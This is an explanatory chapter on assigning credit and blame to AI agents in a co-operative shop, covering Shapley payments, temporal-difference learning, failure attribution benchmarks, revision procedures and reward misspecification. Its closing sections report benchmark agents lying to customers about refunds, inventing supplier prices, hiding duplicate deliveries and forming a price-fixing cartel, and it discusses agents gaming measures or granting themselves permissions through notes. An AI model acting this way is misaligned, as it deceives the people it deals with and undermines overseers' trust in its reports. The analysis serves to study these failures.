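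3. A coordinator calculates the Shapley values and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the calculation is right, without revealing the agents' strategies.
4. A smart contract checks the proof and pays the agents.

Xia and colleagues tested it with teams of four to ten agents that traded ether on price data from 2022 to 2024. The score was based on return relative to risk. For ten agents, checking the proof used about 27,000 gas, the unit Ethereum uses to charge for computation. Doing the whole calculation on the blockchain would have used 28.6 million. Producing the proof took about 12 minutes.

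The tests measured cost and speed, not whether agents paid in this way trade better or more honestly. Xia and colleagues argue that honesty is each agent's best strategy because the system would catch any tampering. But the proof establishes only that the payments follow from the recorded scores, and those scores could reward the wrong behaviour.

An agent's owner might also gain without tampering. If two agents are worth £100 together and nothing apart, each gets £50. If one owner splits their agent into two programs that are both essential, the £100 is divided equally among three, and that owner collects about £67. The proof would still show that the division was correct. This is a practical worry in a DAO, where one person can easily control several addresses.

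When agents trade on old prices, a program can also test the missing combinations easily. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations, and the program can run each of them over the same weeks. Few organisations can rerun a past period with different combinations.

### When results come late

Credit also has to be assigned over time, as when a decision made in March affects whether a household renews in January. Learning programs usually discount late results by multiplying a result *k* periods away by γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With a monthly γ of 0.9, a £1,000 loss in ten months counts as only £349, so an agent would accept it in return for £400 now. With a γ of 0.99, the loss counts as £904, and the agent would refuse. Although γ may look like a technical setting, whoever sets it is deciding how much the members' future matters.

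Discounting doesn't show which earlier step led to the result. Temporal-difference learning does this by passing credit back one stage at a time. The program keeps an estimate, *V*, of what each stage is worth. When a case moves from stage *s* to stage *s′* and brings in a reward *r*, the program updates its estimate:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)]

The number α sets how far each new case moves the estimate. Suppose newcomers attend a tasting evening, take out a trial membership, become regular customers and finally renew, which is worth £100 to the shop. With α at 0.5, γ at 1 and every estimate starting at zero, the estimates develop like this:

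| After newcomer | Tasting | Trial membership | Regular customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0 | £0 | £50 |
| 2 | £0 | £25 | £75 |
| 3 | £12.50 | £50 | £87.50 |
| 4 | £31.25 | £68.75 | £93.75 |

After the second newcomer, for example, the estimate for a trial membership moves halfway from zero to the program's current estimate of £50 for a regular customer. If everyone renews, all three estimates approach £100. This helps with later newcomers, because the program can credit a tasting as soon as somebody takes out a trial, months before that person renews.

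The method depends on how well the stages describe people. If the marketer starts giving a £20 voucher with each trial, some people will sign up only for the voucher. The program still assigns their trials the same value as everyone else's, so the marketer gets credit for renewals that never come. The estimates will fall only after those people have left.

People in organisations have to solve the same problem without a formula. Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004), in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, studied actions that earn nothing themselves but make possible later actions that do. A rat in a T-shaped maze either finds food or doesn't after one turn, but in a labyrinth it has to make many turns before it reaches any. In their mathematical model, people repeat a complicated task and gradually estimate the value of each preparatory step. The paper also examines partial knowledge, such as knowing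 a few positions in the maze or a roundabout route through it.

A committee often has knowledge of this kind. If it knows that households in the cooking club nearly always renew, it can start crediting whatever brings people into the club, even if it understands little else about loyalty. It can also learn from others' experience. *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems* looks at what organisations can take from outside, and an older co-operative could probably tell the shop what its own loyal members did in their first months.

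### Early indicators

The shop can also use an early indicator, an early measurement that stands in for a later result. Suppose 95 per cent of households that shop weekly in June renew in January, compared with 60 per cent of those that shop monthly. If a price rise leads 40 households to shop monthly instead of weekly, the committee can forecast a loss of 14 renewals (40 × 0.35) about seven months early.

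The forecast assumes that frequent shopping causes people to renew, but perhaps people who live nearby tend to do both. If so, a voucher that gets 40 monthly shoppers to come every week in June would add 14 renewals to the forecast but might not lead to any extra renewals.

An indicator also misses any effect on the result that doesn't change the indicator. If the shop ends its delivery round in October, households that have paid for the year may keep shopping every week and then leave in January. The committee can test an indicator on past decisions by checking whether it moved in the same direction as renewals, and by how much. Until January, the committee should treat any credit based on the indicator as provisional.

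### Finding the agent and step behind a failure

When a team of agents fails at a single task, its log allows a more detailed investigation. Suppose the shop receives 400 litres of milk instead of 40. The buying agent may have misread the stock figure, or another agent may have given it the wrong one. Researchers use the term failure attribution for the task of finding the source of such a failure. A person or program must identify from the log which agent was responsible and which step was decisive, usually the earliest serious error that nobody later corrected.

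Much of this research uses Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed tasks in which experts marked the responsible agent and step. Early methods did badly, whether they gave a model the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly halved it to narrow down the error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the early results for finding the step as close to random, and *AgenTracer* reports that leading reasoning models were generally less than 10 per cent accurate.

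Newer models do much better on the same test. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked several of them directly, including Claude Opus 5. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards through the messages in which one agent handed work to another, so that the model concentrates on the steps that shaped the result. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 harder failures, with an average of 156 steps. Its method, RCTA, picks out suspicious steps and checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction.

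| Logs | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Who&When, long | Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Who&When, all | CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA, all | RCTA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA, sample of 200 | RCTA with GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.5% | 30.0% |

Small differences between these scores mean little. The percentages for the long Who&When logs are consistent with a test of only 28 logs, so the older Opus 4.8, which found the exact step in 39.3 per cent of them, would have beaten Opus 5 by one log. CoLFA found four more steps out of 184 than its best rival, though it used only a fifth as much text per log.

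CoLFA's Who&When scores also overstate how well it would work for the shop, because Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each failed task, which the shop would rarely have. On LongRCA, where the model didn't get the answers, CoLFA found the exact step in 22 to 24 per cent of cases. The scores for naming the agent also need to be compared with a baseline. On LongRCA, always blaming the role that people most often blamed in each type of task would be right 40.3 per cent of the time.

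A model's internal activity may contain information that its answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple program to read the internal activity of small models. With one model on the short logs, the program found the right step 47.6 per cent of the time, compared with at most 14.3 per cent when they asked the model itself.

Assigning credit is difficult partly because people disagree about the right answer. When two people independently labelled the same LongRCA log, they named the same role 66.1 per cent of the time and the same step 40.3 per cent. In 38.1 per cent of cases, they chose steps more than 20 apart. In a study by In and colleagues, three experts marked every step that they thought contributed to a failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. One expert might think an agent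 should have searched the web first, while another accepts that it started by writing code.

In and colleagues conclude that there is often more than one reasonable answer, and that a tool should produce a ranked list of suspects. On long logs, combining three models from different families matched the experts' ranking better than running one model three times. A committee could use such a list to decide what to look at first, but shouldn't dismiss an agent based on it.

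### Rerunning a failure

A log may show that an error came before a failure, but the task might have failed without it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should rerun the task from a saved point with only that thing changed.

*Who&When Pro* uses reruns to create failures with known causes. *ReCast* (2026) describes the procedure, which inserts one error into a successful run, lets the agents continue, and keeps the case only if the task now fails. This has produced 12,326 failures. Their labels are better evidence of cause than an expert's opinion, but the errors are artificial and the logs are short, averaging 7.5 steps.

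Reruns can also separate an agent's mistakes from those it inherited. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test called ChainSWE, in which agents fixed a series of software bugs. The agents fixed 58.9 per cent of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct version of the program, but only 36.5 per cent when they started from the version that earlier fixes had produced. Anyone who scored only the last agent in the chain would have blamed it for many failures that began earlier.

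A rerun is useful only if it starts from the same conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task with random tool failures and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states, and in 20 of the 24 when tool failures were more common. The saved files had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference.

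The committee could rerun the milk order in a test copy of the shop's software, ten times with the suspicious step corrected and ten times with nothing changed. If the order comes out right eight times with the correction and three times without it, the step probably mattered, though chance could still explain a gap of that size. If it comes out right eight times either way, the step was probably harmless and the original failure was bad luck. Luo and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting the steps that CoLFA identifies makes the tasks succeed.

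### Cause, blame and legal responsibility

An agent can cause a loss without deserving blame for it. Suppose the pricing agent sells cheddar below cost for a weekend because a volunteer uploaded last year's price list. Either a correct price from the agent or a correct list from the volunteer would have prevented the loss.

When an agent merely carries out an instruction that already contained the error, Zhang and colleagues blame the instruction. They also allow the responsible role to differ from the one that took the decisive step, whereas CoLFA always assigns responsibility to the role that took it. Choosing between these rules means deciding what agents owe the rest of the team, which more accurate measurement would not settle.

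To judge blame, the committee should ask what the agent or volunteer could have known, what the job required, and whether there was a sensible alternative. Bad conduct can deserve blame even if it causes no loss. For example, the false invoices in Bottleneck Labs' trial brought in no money, so a score based on profit would not have reflected them.

Legal responsibility falls on people and organisations. A program owns nothing and can't pay compensation. If the marketing agent promises refunds that the shop can't afford, a member's claim is against the shop, and the shop can't defend itself by showing that the agent earned only £25 of each week's £100. The shop may be able to recover some of the money from the agent's supplier, depending on their contract. The committee members might also have to show that they supervised the agent properly. For that they need a record of who approved its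 mandate, who gave it access and who was supposed to check its work.

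## Changing agents and rules after seeing results

Once the committee has some idea of what went wrong and why, it has to choose what to change. After the buying agent ordered 400 litres of milk instead of 40, the committee could correct the agent's notes, tell it to double-check large orders, have a different agent order milk, have the model retrained, or ask the members to ban agents from ordering fresh food. The committee can undo a corrected note in a minute, but reversing a members' vote may take a year.

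### Five things to revise

| What changes | How feedback enters | How fast it acts | How to restore the earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored notes | The agent or a volunteer writes down a lesson | The next time the software loads the note | Reload a saved copy |
| Instructions and procedures | A person edits the text after a review | From the next task | Put back the old text and remove notes written under the new one |
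| Which agent holds authority | The committee compares results and moves access from one agent to another | The same day for software, weeks for staff and suppliers | Move the access back and tell everyone again |
| The model's weights | Training adjusts them, using examples or scores | After the training and a new round of tests | Load the old weights, if somebody kept them |
| The organisation's rules | Members debate and vote | Weeks or months | Hold another vote, which may fail |

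The weights are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns one text into another. Reloading an old set can be quick, but nobody can find and delete a single bad lesson in the weights the way they could delete a note. The shop rents its models, so its weights will mostly change when a supplier replaces a model, and the supplier may withdraw the old one.

Restoring a file doesn't reverse what the agent did in the meantime, and it may not even return the agent to its earlier state. Suppose the committee tells the pricing agent to favour high profit margins, regrets it after a month and puts the old instructions back. If the agent's notes from that month still include "members accept a 5 per cent rise on cheese", that note will keep influencing its prices. A saved version of the agent should therefore include its notes, instructions, tools, permissions and the name of the model, all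 from the same moment.

It usually makes sense to try the smallest change that could fix the problem. But if the pricing agent needs three new notes a month about exceptions to one instruction, the instruction is probably wrong, and more notes will make that harder to see.

### Learning from written experience

An agent can improve without a change to its weights if it writes down what it learned and reads it before the next task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Agentic Context Engineering*. One copy of a model attempts a task, a second works out lessons from the attempt, and a third adds them as separate entries to a "playbook". On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated phone apps, the average success rate of an agent built on the model DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 42.4 to 59.4 per cent.

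The AppWorld agents could see whether their code had worked. Without reliable feedback, the method could make agents worse, as one would expect if they record wrong lessons as readily as right ones. The members' shop has reliable feedback on unsold bread but very little on why a household left, so the buying agent's notes on bread are more trustworthy than any agent's notes on loyalty.

An agent that rewrites all its notes at each step can lose most of them. In one run of an older method that worked this way, the notes shrank in a single step from 18,282 tokens (word fragments) to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent had scored without notes. Adding and correcting separate entries avoids this and lets a person see what changed.

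Agents can perform better with fewer, carefully chosen notes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong et al., 2025) found that agents tend to copy the past cases they retrieve, including the mistakes. Choosing carefully which cases to store and delete raised performance by an average of ten percentage points compared with keeping everything. A committee could do the same by having a volunteer review the notes every month and delete any that nobody can support with a result.

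### Luna and the lost handbook

A stored note affects a decision only if the software includes it in the text the model reads when deciding. Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market in San Francisco, had written an employee handbook with a rule on lateness. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.

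One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Since only six shifts started on time, a formal warning was due by the ninth shift, when the employee must have been late at least three times, unless the shifts were far apart or Luna had excused the lateness. But the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, in the words of Luna's developer, Andon Labs, and Luna kept forgiving the employee. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna did give warnings and arrange extra training over several months, but took no contractual action.

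Andon Labs staff eventually told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, it agreed to dismissal only after further prompting, and by then staff had told it about earlier warnings. So Luna had apparently lost track of the employee's record as well as the rule. Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna had advised delivering the news in a conversation, which meant that a person would have to do it.

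Staff chose the moment for Luna's decision, supplied the missing facts and asked a question that hinted at the answer. Andon Labs acknowledged that Luna had "needed a nudge". Headlines such as Perrigo's (2026) *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* therefore overstate Luna's part in the decision. Andon Labs also replayed the case with other models and reported that the most advanced would have made the same decision, while weaker ones would have been more hesitant. If the replays included the staff's prompting, they tested the models' judgment but not whether any of them would have remembered the rule without it.

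A better model might not have solved the problem, because the rule needed only a count of late arrivals. An ordinary program could have counted them and shown Luna the handbook page after the third. Luna's own way of getting help would not have caught the mistake. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, says that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day and asks "the Board" when it meets a constraint such as a broken tool or a strategic uncertainty. An agent that has lost a rule meets no such constraint, so it has no reason to ask.

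The correction also seems to have been narrow. Luna applied its rule to one unreliable employee but did not become more careful about reliability when hiring. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that, soon after the dismissal, Luna recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified. After correcting an agent, a committee should test it on a similar case from a different part of the job.

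Press reports disagree about which model Luna was using. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8 and The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of them may be wrong, or Andon Labs may have changed the model during those months. A public record of the model versions Luna used would settle this.

### Superstitious learning

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, use the term superstitious learning for cases where people feel strongly that experience has taught them something but are wrong about how their actions affected the results. Almost anything an organisation does seems to work in good times. In bad times it keeps replacing methods that may have been fine, because nothing seems to work.

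AI agents can learn superstitions quickly because they can write a lesson after every task. Suppose the marketing agent makes one change to the weekly email each week for 20 weeks, none of the changes affects sales, and half of all weeks have above-average sales. Above-average sales will still follow about ten of the changes. If the agent records each of these as a success, it will have about ten false lessons, which it will later read as facts.

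If each change had to be followed by a longer streak, such as five good weeks in a row, fewer than one in 20 ineffective changes would pass by luck. But a useful change that raises the chance of a good week from 50 to 60 per cent would pass only about 8 per cent of the time. It is better to compare a similar number of weeks with and without the change, and to record both counts in the note. A later reader can see how weak the evidence is from "14 of 20 weeks were good with a recipe in the email, and 10 of 20 without", but not from "Recipes increase sales".

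People also misjudge why agents get bad results. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson blamed a shop's losses on the lenient management and poor business intuition of Luna, the agent running it. Leniency may have contributed, since the shop sometimes stayed closed for hours when the employee was late. But the shop's revenue did not even cover the cost of the model, so stricter discipline would probably have made little difference to the total. Making Luna much stricter could harm the staff without making the shop profitable. Petersson also worries that developers are training models to be more ruthless.

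### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) describe a different error in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. An organisation that drops an option after early bad luck stops collecting the evidence that could have corrected its opinion. Denrell and March call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even a cold one.

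Suppose the pricing agent tries a Friday offer on bread that either gains £30 or loses £20, with equal chances. The offer gains £5 on average. The agent stops as soon as the running average is negative. Three Fridays can go in eight equally likely ways:

- In four of the eight, the first Friday loses £20 and the agent stops at once.
- In one, the first Friday gains £30 and the next two lose £20 each. The average is then (30 − 20 − 20) ÷ 3, or −£3.33, and the agent stops.
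- In the other three, the average never becomes negative and the agent continues.

So after three trials, the agent has dropped a profitable offer in five cases out of eight, or 62.5 per cent. If it carried on indefinitely under the same rule, it would drop the offer about 75 per cent of the time, mostly because of the first few results.

An agent tends to correct the opposite mistake, which is overrating a bad offer. If the offer starts with a lucky £30, the agent keeps using it and soon sees the losses. But an agent that drops a good offer after an unlucky first loss never sees the later gains. Denrell and March conclude that learning from experience is biased against new and risky options. The option that looks safest in an agent's notes may simply be the one whose results vary least.

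Decisions about people have the same problem. Luna rejected job applications from computer science students because they lacked retail experience. It will never learn whether they would have been good at the work, because the shop has records only of people it hired. If the experienced staff do reasonably well, the rule will appear to work even if the students would have done better.

### What exploration costs

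The remedy is planned exploration, which means trying an option a set number of times or returning to it occasionally even when it looks worse. It costs money when the option really is worse. Suppose the agent can't tell whether it has the good offer or a bad one that gains £20 or loses £30 with equal chances, for an average loss of £5:

| When the agent drops an offer with a negative average | Good offer dropped | Bad offer kept | Average cost of testing the bad offer |
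|---|---|---|---|
| After any of the first 10 trials | 68% | 10% | £14 |
| Only after 10 trials | 17% | 38% | £50 |
| Only after 50 trials | 6% | 10% | £250 |

Waiting for ten trials makes the committee less likely to drop a good offer but more likely to keep a bad one, so it needs to review the offer again later. Fifty trials are more accurate, but they take a year of Fridays and cost £250 if the offer is bad. Risking £250 is worthwhile only if the shop expects to use a good offer for a long time, because a good offer earning £5 a week would take about another year to earn that much.

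The committee could make exploration cheaper by trying the offer on several days a week or asking another co-operative for its results. It could also keep a smaller version running, such as an offer on ten loaves, as long as that version behaves like the full one.

Retrying a rejected option one week in ten costs about £26 a year if the option is £5 a week worse, but it produces only about five results a year. These results vary so much that an average of five would often be wrong by £10 or more, so the committee should add the new results to the earlier record instead of starting a new count.

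Some options shouldn't be tried as experiments, however useful the information might be. The shop shouldn't dismiss staff at random to find out whether dismissals improve punctuality. If a trial could seriously hurt someone, the committee has to accept that it will know less.

### When people learn too

So far the Friday offer has had the same odds every week. But when an organisation changes a rule, the people under it change their behaviour, so the rule's early results may be a poor guide to its later ones. In 2020, Zheng, Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce first published *The AI Economist*, which studied this by having a tax system and its taxpayers learn together.

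In its main simulation, a few workers gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for coins. Some were more skilled than others. Each worker learned by trial and error to earn more coins for less effort. An AI planner set a tax rate for each income band, and the simulation shared the revenue equally among the workers. The planner's score was productivity (total income) multiplied by equality, which runs from 0 (one worker has everything) to 1 (all have the same). A tax that cut total income from 1,000 coins to 900 but raised equality from 0.5 to 0.65 would raise the score from 500 to 585.

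Learning is unstable when the planner and the workers learn at the same time. If the planner changes taxes while the workers are still learning, it reacts to mistakes they are about to correct, and the workers react to taxes that are about to change. Zheng, Trott and colleagues therefore let the workers learn without taxes first, then introduced taxes and gradually raised the highest rate the planner could set.

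In the 2020 results, the planner's taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent compared with no taxes. The score therefore rose by about 31 per cent. It was 16 per cent higher than under the Saez formula, a leading method in economics for setting taxes according to how strongly incomes respond to them. The planner's advantage held even though some workers learned to reduce their tax bills by shifting income between tax periods.

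There are good reasons to doubt that such taxes would work in a real country. The simulation had a handful of workers who cared only about coins and effort, and who had no families, employers, elections or chance to emigrate. The planner could also restart its economy many thousands of times, which no government can do. When the researchers tried the planner's taxes on paid online participants in a simpler version of the game, the large advantage disappeared, and the balance between equality and productivity was about the same as under the Saez formula. Koster and colleagues' Democratic AI had a better safeguard, because it learned from how people played and voted.

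Later work replaced the specially trained workers with language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten, Li and colleagues gave up to 100 AI workers personal profiles based on US census data. The planner was also a language model, and it revised the taxes using a written record of earlier taxes and their results, without retraining. Its taxes produced more total welfare than the Saez formula, and letting the workers vote at intervals raised welfare further.

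The census profiles make the workers more varied, but not necessarily more realistic. A model that plays a nurse with two children may repeat what people write about taxes, which can differ from what they do when their pay changes. If the planner and the workers run on the same model, the taxes may do well in the simulation only because both make the same mistake about how people behave.

The more useful lesson for the members' shop is that rules should change more slowly than people adapt to them. Suppose a new £2 delivery charge will eventually reduce weekly orders from 200 to 120, with a quarter of the remaining drop happening every two weeks. After two weeks, the shop still gets 180 orders a week. A committee that reviews the charge then will conclude that members hardly mind, and may raise it to £3. It would then be unable to tell which later cancellations came from the first charge.

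### A revision procedure

For the shop, a workable procedure has six steps:

1. A volunteer writes down the problem, the proposed change, the result the committee expects, and what would make it change its mind.
2. The committee saves the whole current version under a number and tries restoring it on a test copy.
3. It makes one change. If two are urgent, it introduces them in different departments or several weeks apart.
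4. It sets an early date to check for harm and a later one to judge the benefit, after people have had time to adapt.
5. On the later date it keeps the change, restores the old version or extends the trial. If nobody holds the review, the software restores the old version automatically.
6. If it drops an option because of poor results, it records how many trials there were and sets a date to consider trying it again.

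Any volunteer should be able to restore the last saved version at once if a change seems to be doing harm. Writing a new instruction in a hurry is riskier because nobody will have tested it. A quick return to the old version could cause the hot stove effect, which is why the sixth step matters.

The amount of evidence should depend on how much the change affects and how hard it is to undo:

| Change | Who approves it | Evidence |
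|---|---|---|
| A fact in the notes, such as a supplier's new hours | The agent, which logs it | The message or document it came from |
| A lesson in the notes about what works | One volunteer | At least 20 results with the method and 20 without |
| An instruction or procedure | Two volunteers | A test on last year's cases, then a trial on new ones |
| A new model, or authority for a different agent | The committee | The full series of tests for a new agent |
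| A rule that governs the agents | A members' meeting | An independent review and a written case against the change |

The thresholds are starting points. Twenty results are plenty to detect a change that halves the waste from unsold bread, but too few to detect one that adds 2 per cent to sales. For changes that have small effects and are easy to reverse, the committee may prefer to accept more mistakes and save time.

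Changes to the rules that govern the agents need stricter approval than other changes, because a mistake in one of these rules can hide or permit many other mistakes. These rules include the agents' spending limits, who checks their work, which records they must keep, and this procedure for changing agents and rules. An agent may point out that a rule is causing problems, but people should write the new one.

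The committee should classify a change by what it does, regardless of where the text is stored. Suppose the buying agent adds a note that reads "invoices under £500 from regular suppliers need no check". This removes a check on spending, so it should go to the members, even though it looks like a lesson about saving time, which would need only one volunteer's approval under the table above. A volunteer who reviews the notes each month should look for words such as "approval", "limit", "check" and "always", and decide whether the agent has used each note containing them to record something it learned or to give itself a permission.

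## When the score rises and the organisation gets worse

The committee revises an agent when its results are disappointing. If profit goes up while the shop gets worse, nobody sees a reason to revise the agent responsible, and it may get more authority. The usual cause is reward misspecification, which means that the score doesn't match the objective, so raising the score can leave the members with less of what they want.

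An agent may pursue a score because it was instructed to or because its training rewarded high scores. Even an agent that has no information about the score can cause trouble if the committee keeps only the version that scored best each quarter.

### Four kinds of mismatch

| Mismatch | What the agent does | Score | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing cost | Changes 300 prices a week | Profit rises by £40 a week | Volunteers spend five hours a week replacing labels, and some resign |
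| A short horizon | Cancels the freezer service in December | Annual profit rises by £600 | A £3,000 repair in February |
| A measure the agent can alter | Records its own deliveries as punctual | 100 per cent on time | The shelves are as empty as before |
| A proxy that holds only under ordinary behaviour | Puts a quiz in the weekly email to get replies | Replies triple | Members buy no more than before |

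The quiz is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Replies used to indicate interest in the shop because members had no other reason to write. Once the marketing agent is judged on replies, it finds ways to get them from uninterested people. Event Horizon's vote counts at Arbitrum had the same weakness, since they measured how many people took part only as long as people cast the votes.

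People often call all four mismatches Goodhart's law, but the remedies differ. The committee can add volunteers' hours to the costs and take the delivery records away from the buying agent. The replies have no such simple fix, because any other sign of interest could fail in the same way.

The objective suggested earlier for the pricing agent, profit plus members' savings on a standard basket, also has a loophole. Suppose each of the 600 households spends £50 a week at the shop, including £20 on items in the basket. The agent cuts the basket prices by 10 per cent and raises all the others by 10 per cent, which its yearly limit allows. Each household saves £2 on the basket and pays £3 more for everything else. If members buy the same things as before, profit rises by £600 a week and the recorded savings are £1,200, so the score goes up by £1,800. But members are £600 a week worse off, which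 cancels out the extra profit. The limit of £2 a week on what a change may add to a household's usual shop doesn't prevent this, because each household pays only £1 more.

Noise in a score is a separate problem and easier to fix, because averaging over more weeks reduces it. If weekly profit varies by chance with a standard deviation of £200, the average of four weeks is typically off by about £100, and the average of 100 weeks by about £20. The basket score overstates the gain by £1,800 a week however long the committee collects data, so more data would only make the committee more confident in the wrong figure.

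### A refund refused in December

Suppose a customer asks a vending business for a $5 refund in December, and the owner judges the agent by the bank balance on 31 December. Refusing leaves the balance $5 higher, but the customer then buys $20 less over the following year. If half the price of each sale is profit, the business loses $10 in profit to save $5. An agent that refuses 100 such requests raises its score by $500 but costs the business $1,000 in later profit, a net loss of $500.

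The same agent might pay the refund in January. If the customer would have spent that $20 evenly over the 12 months after the request, refusing on 1 January costs the full $10 before the scoring date, so paying the refund scores better. The two choices score the same with six months left, and refusing scores better after that. An owner who tested the agent in the spring would see it pay refunds and find nothing wrong.

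A later scoring date would only postpone the problem. The owner could instead deduct the expected loss of $10 from the score each time the agent refuses a justified refund. That removes the incentive to refuse, but somebody has to estimate the loss and decide which refunds were justified.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Economists had already studied a related problem in people's jobs. Holmström and Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that a strong reward for a task the employer can measure draws effort away from tasks it can't. They used this to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure part of the work.

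A small example shows how the result arises. A manager spends *s* hours a week on sales, which the shop can measure, and *m* hours on helping members, which it can't. The manager values an hour of either at £6 for its own sake and also gets a bonus of *b* for each hour of selling. The effort costs the manager *s*²/2 + *m*²/2 + *sm*/2 in pounds. Because of the last term, each task is more tiring when the manager already does a lot of the other. The manager adds hours to each task until one more hour would cost as much as it brings in:

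6 + *b* = *s* + *m*/2 for sales, and 6 = *m* + *s*/2 for helping members.

Suppose the shop needs both tasks, so that their value to it is *s* × *m*:

| Bonus per hour of selling | Hours on sales | Hours on members | Value to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| £1.50 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| £3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| £6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, sales rise with every increase in the bonus. A small bonus helps the shop, but the largest makes the manager worthless to it. Holmström and Milgrom consider an extreme case in which the worker finds an hour of one task exactly as tiring as an hour of the other. Any bonus for the measured task then draws every hour to it. If the employer needs both tasks done, a fixed wage is best, provided the worker will do some work without a bonus.

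Some of the model's assumptions fit AI agents better than others. An agent that follows an instruction to raise a score responds to rewards roughly as the model requires. Its effort is limited too, because it can take only so many steps and read only so much text. But the shop can run a second agent on the neglected task for much less than a second manager would cost. Holmström and Milgrom also assume that the employer can't see how the worker spends the day. Software can log every message an agent sends and every tool it uses, so the committee can see far more if someone reads the logs.

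Workers also dislike uncertain pay, which in the model is a reason to keep bonuses small when a measure is noisy. This reason doesn't apply to an AI agent, which has no living expenses. Like a manager, an AI agent can be willing to help members without a bonus, but its willingness comes from training and may change when the supplier replaces the AI model.

The model does not cover the refund example. Refusing a refund takes no more effort than paying it, so giving the agent more time or a colleague would not help.

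### A year judged by the bank balance

Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, is useful for studying misspecification because its score is so simple. The agent pays a $2 daily fee for the machine's site, finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email and stocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. A simulated year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Andon Labs tells the agent in its published instructions that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year, so unsold stock and customers' trust don't count towards the score.

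In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, followed by GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.7. Andon Labs also published what it cost to run three of these models for the simulated year, a cost that the score leaves out:

| Model | Final balance | Cost of the model | Balance minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,705 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $14,324 |
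| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,759 |

Astra's lead over Sol falls from $1,087 to $381 when the cost of the models is included. An owner who chose Astra because it had the highest balance would pay nearly eight times as much as for Sol, for a small improvement.

Some agents also raised their balances by deceiving people. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,018 in early 2026. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, it told a customer that it had processed a refund when it had not. Inc. reports that in one case it offered a customer $3.50 back and then decided against it. In its review of the year, quoted by Claude World, the agent listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars.

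The agent may have been right within the simulation. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the factors that affect sales. If a seller's reputation doesn't affect sales, refusing a refund costs nothing even in the long run, and the simulation rewards conduct that could ruin a real shop.

### False quotes and price-fixing

Newer models still deceive suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soft drink, and its supplier refused its request for a lower price. The model then told a rival supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the rival matched the false price. On an order of 1,000 drinks, that lie would save $350. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices.

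Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers, refused most refunds and wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate deliveries. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could read at the time, or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. This rule excludes ordinary mistakes, but it probably also misses some lies.

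Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' vending machines at the same location. The agents can email one another and trade, but each has its own score. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied having done so. The cartel raised the agents' scores at the expense of customers, whose losses did not affect the scores. Some such agreements broke down quickly. In a game described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

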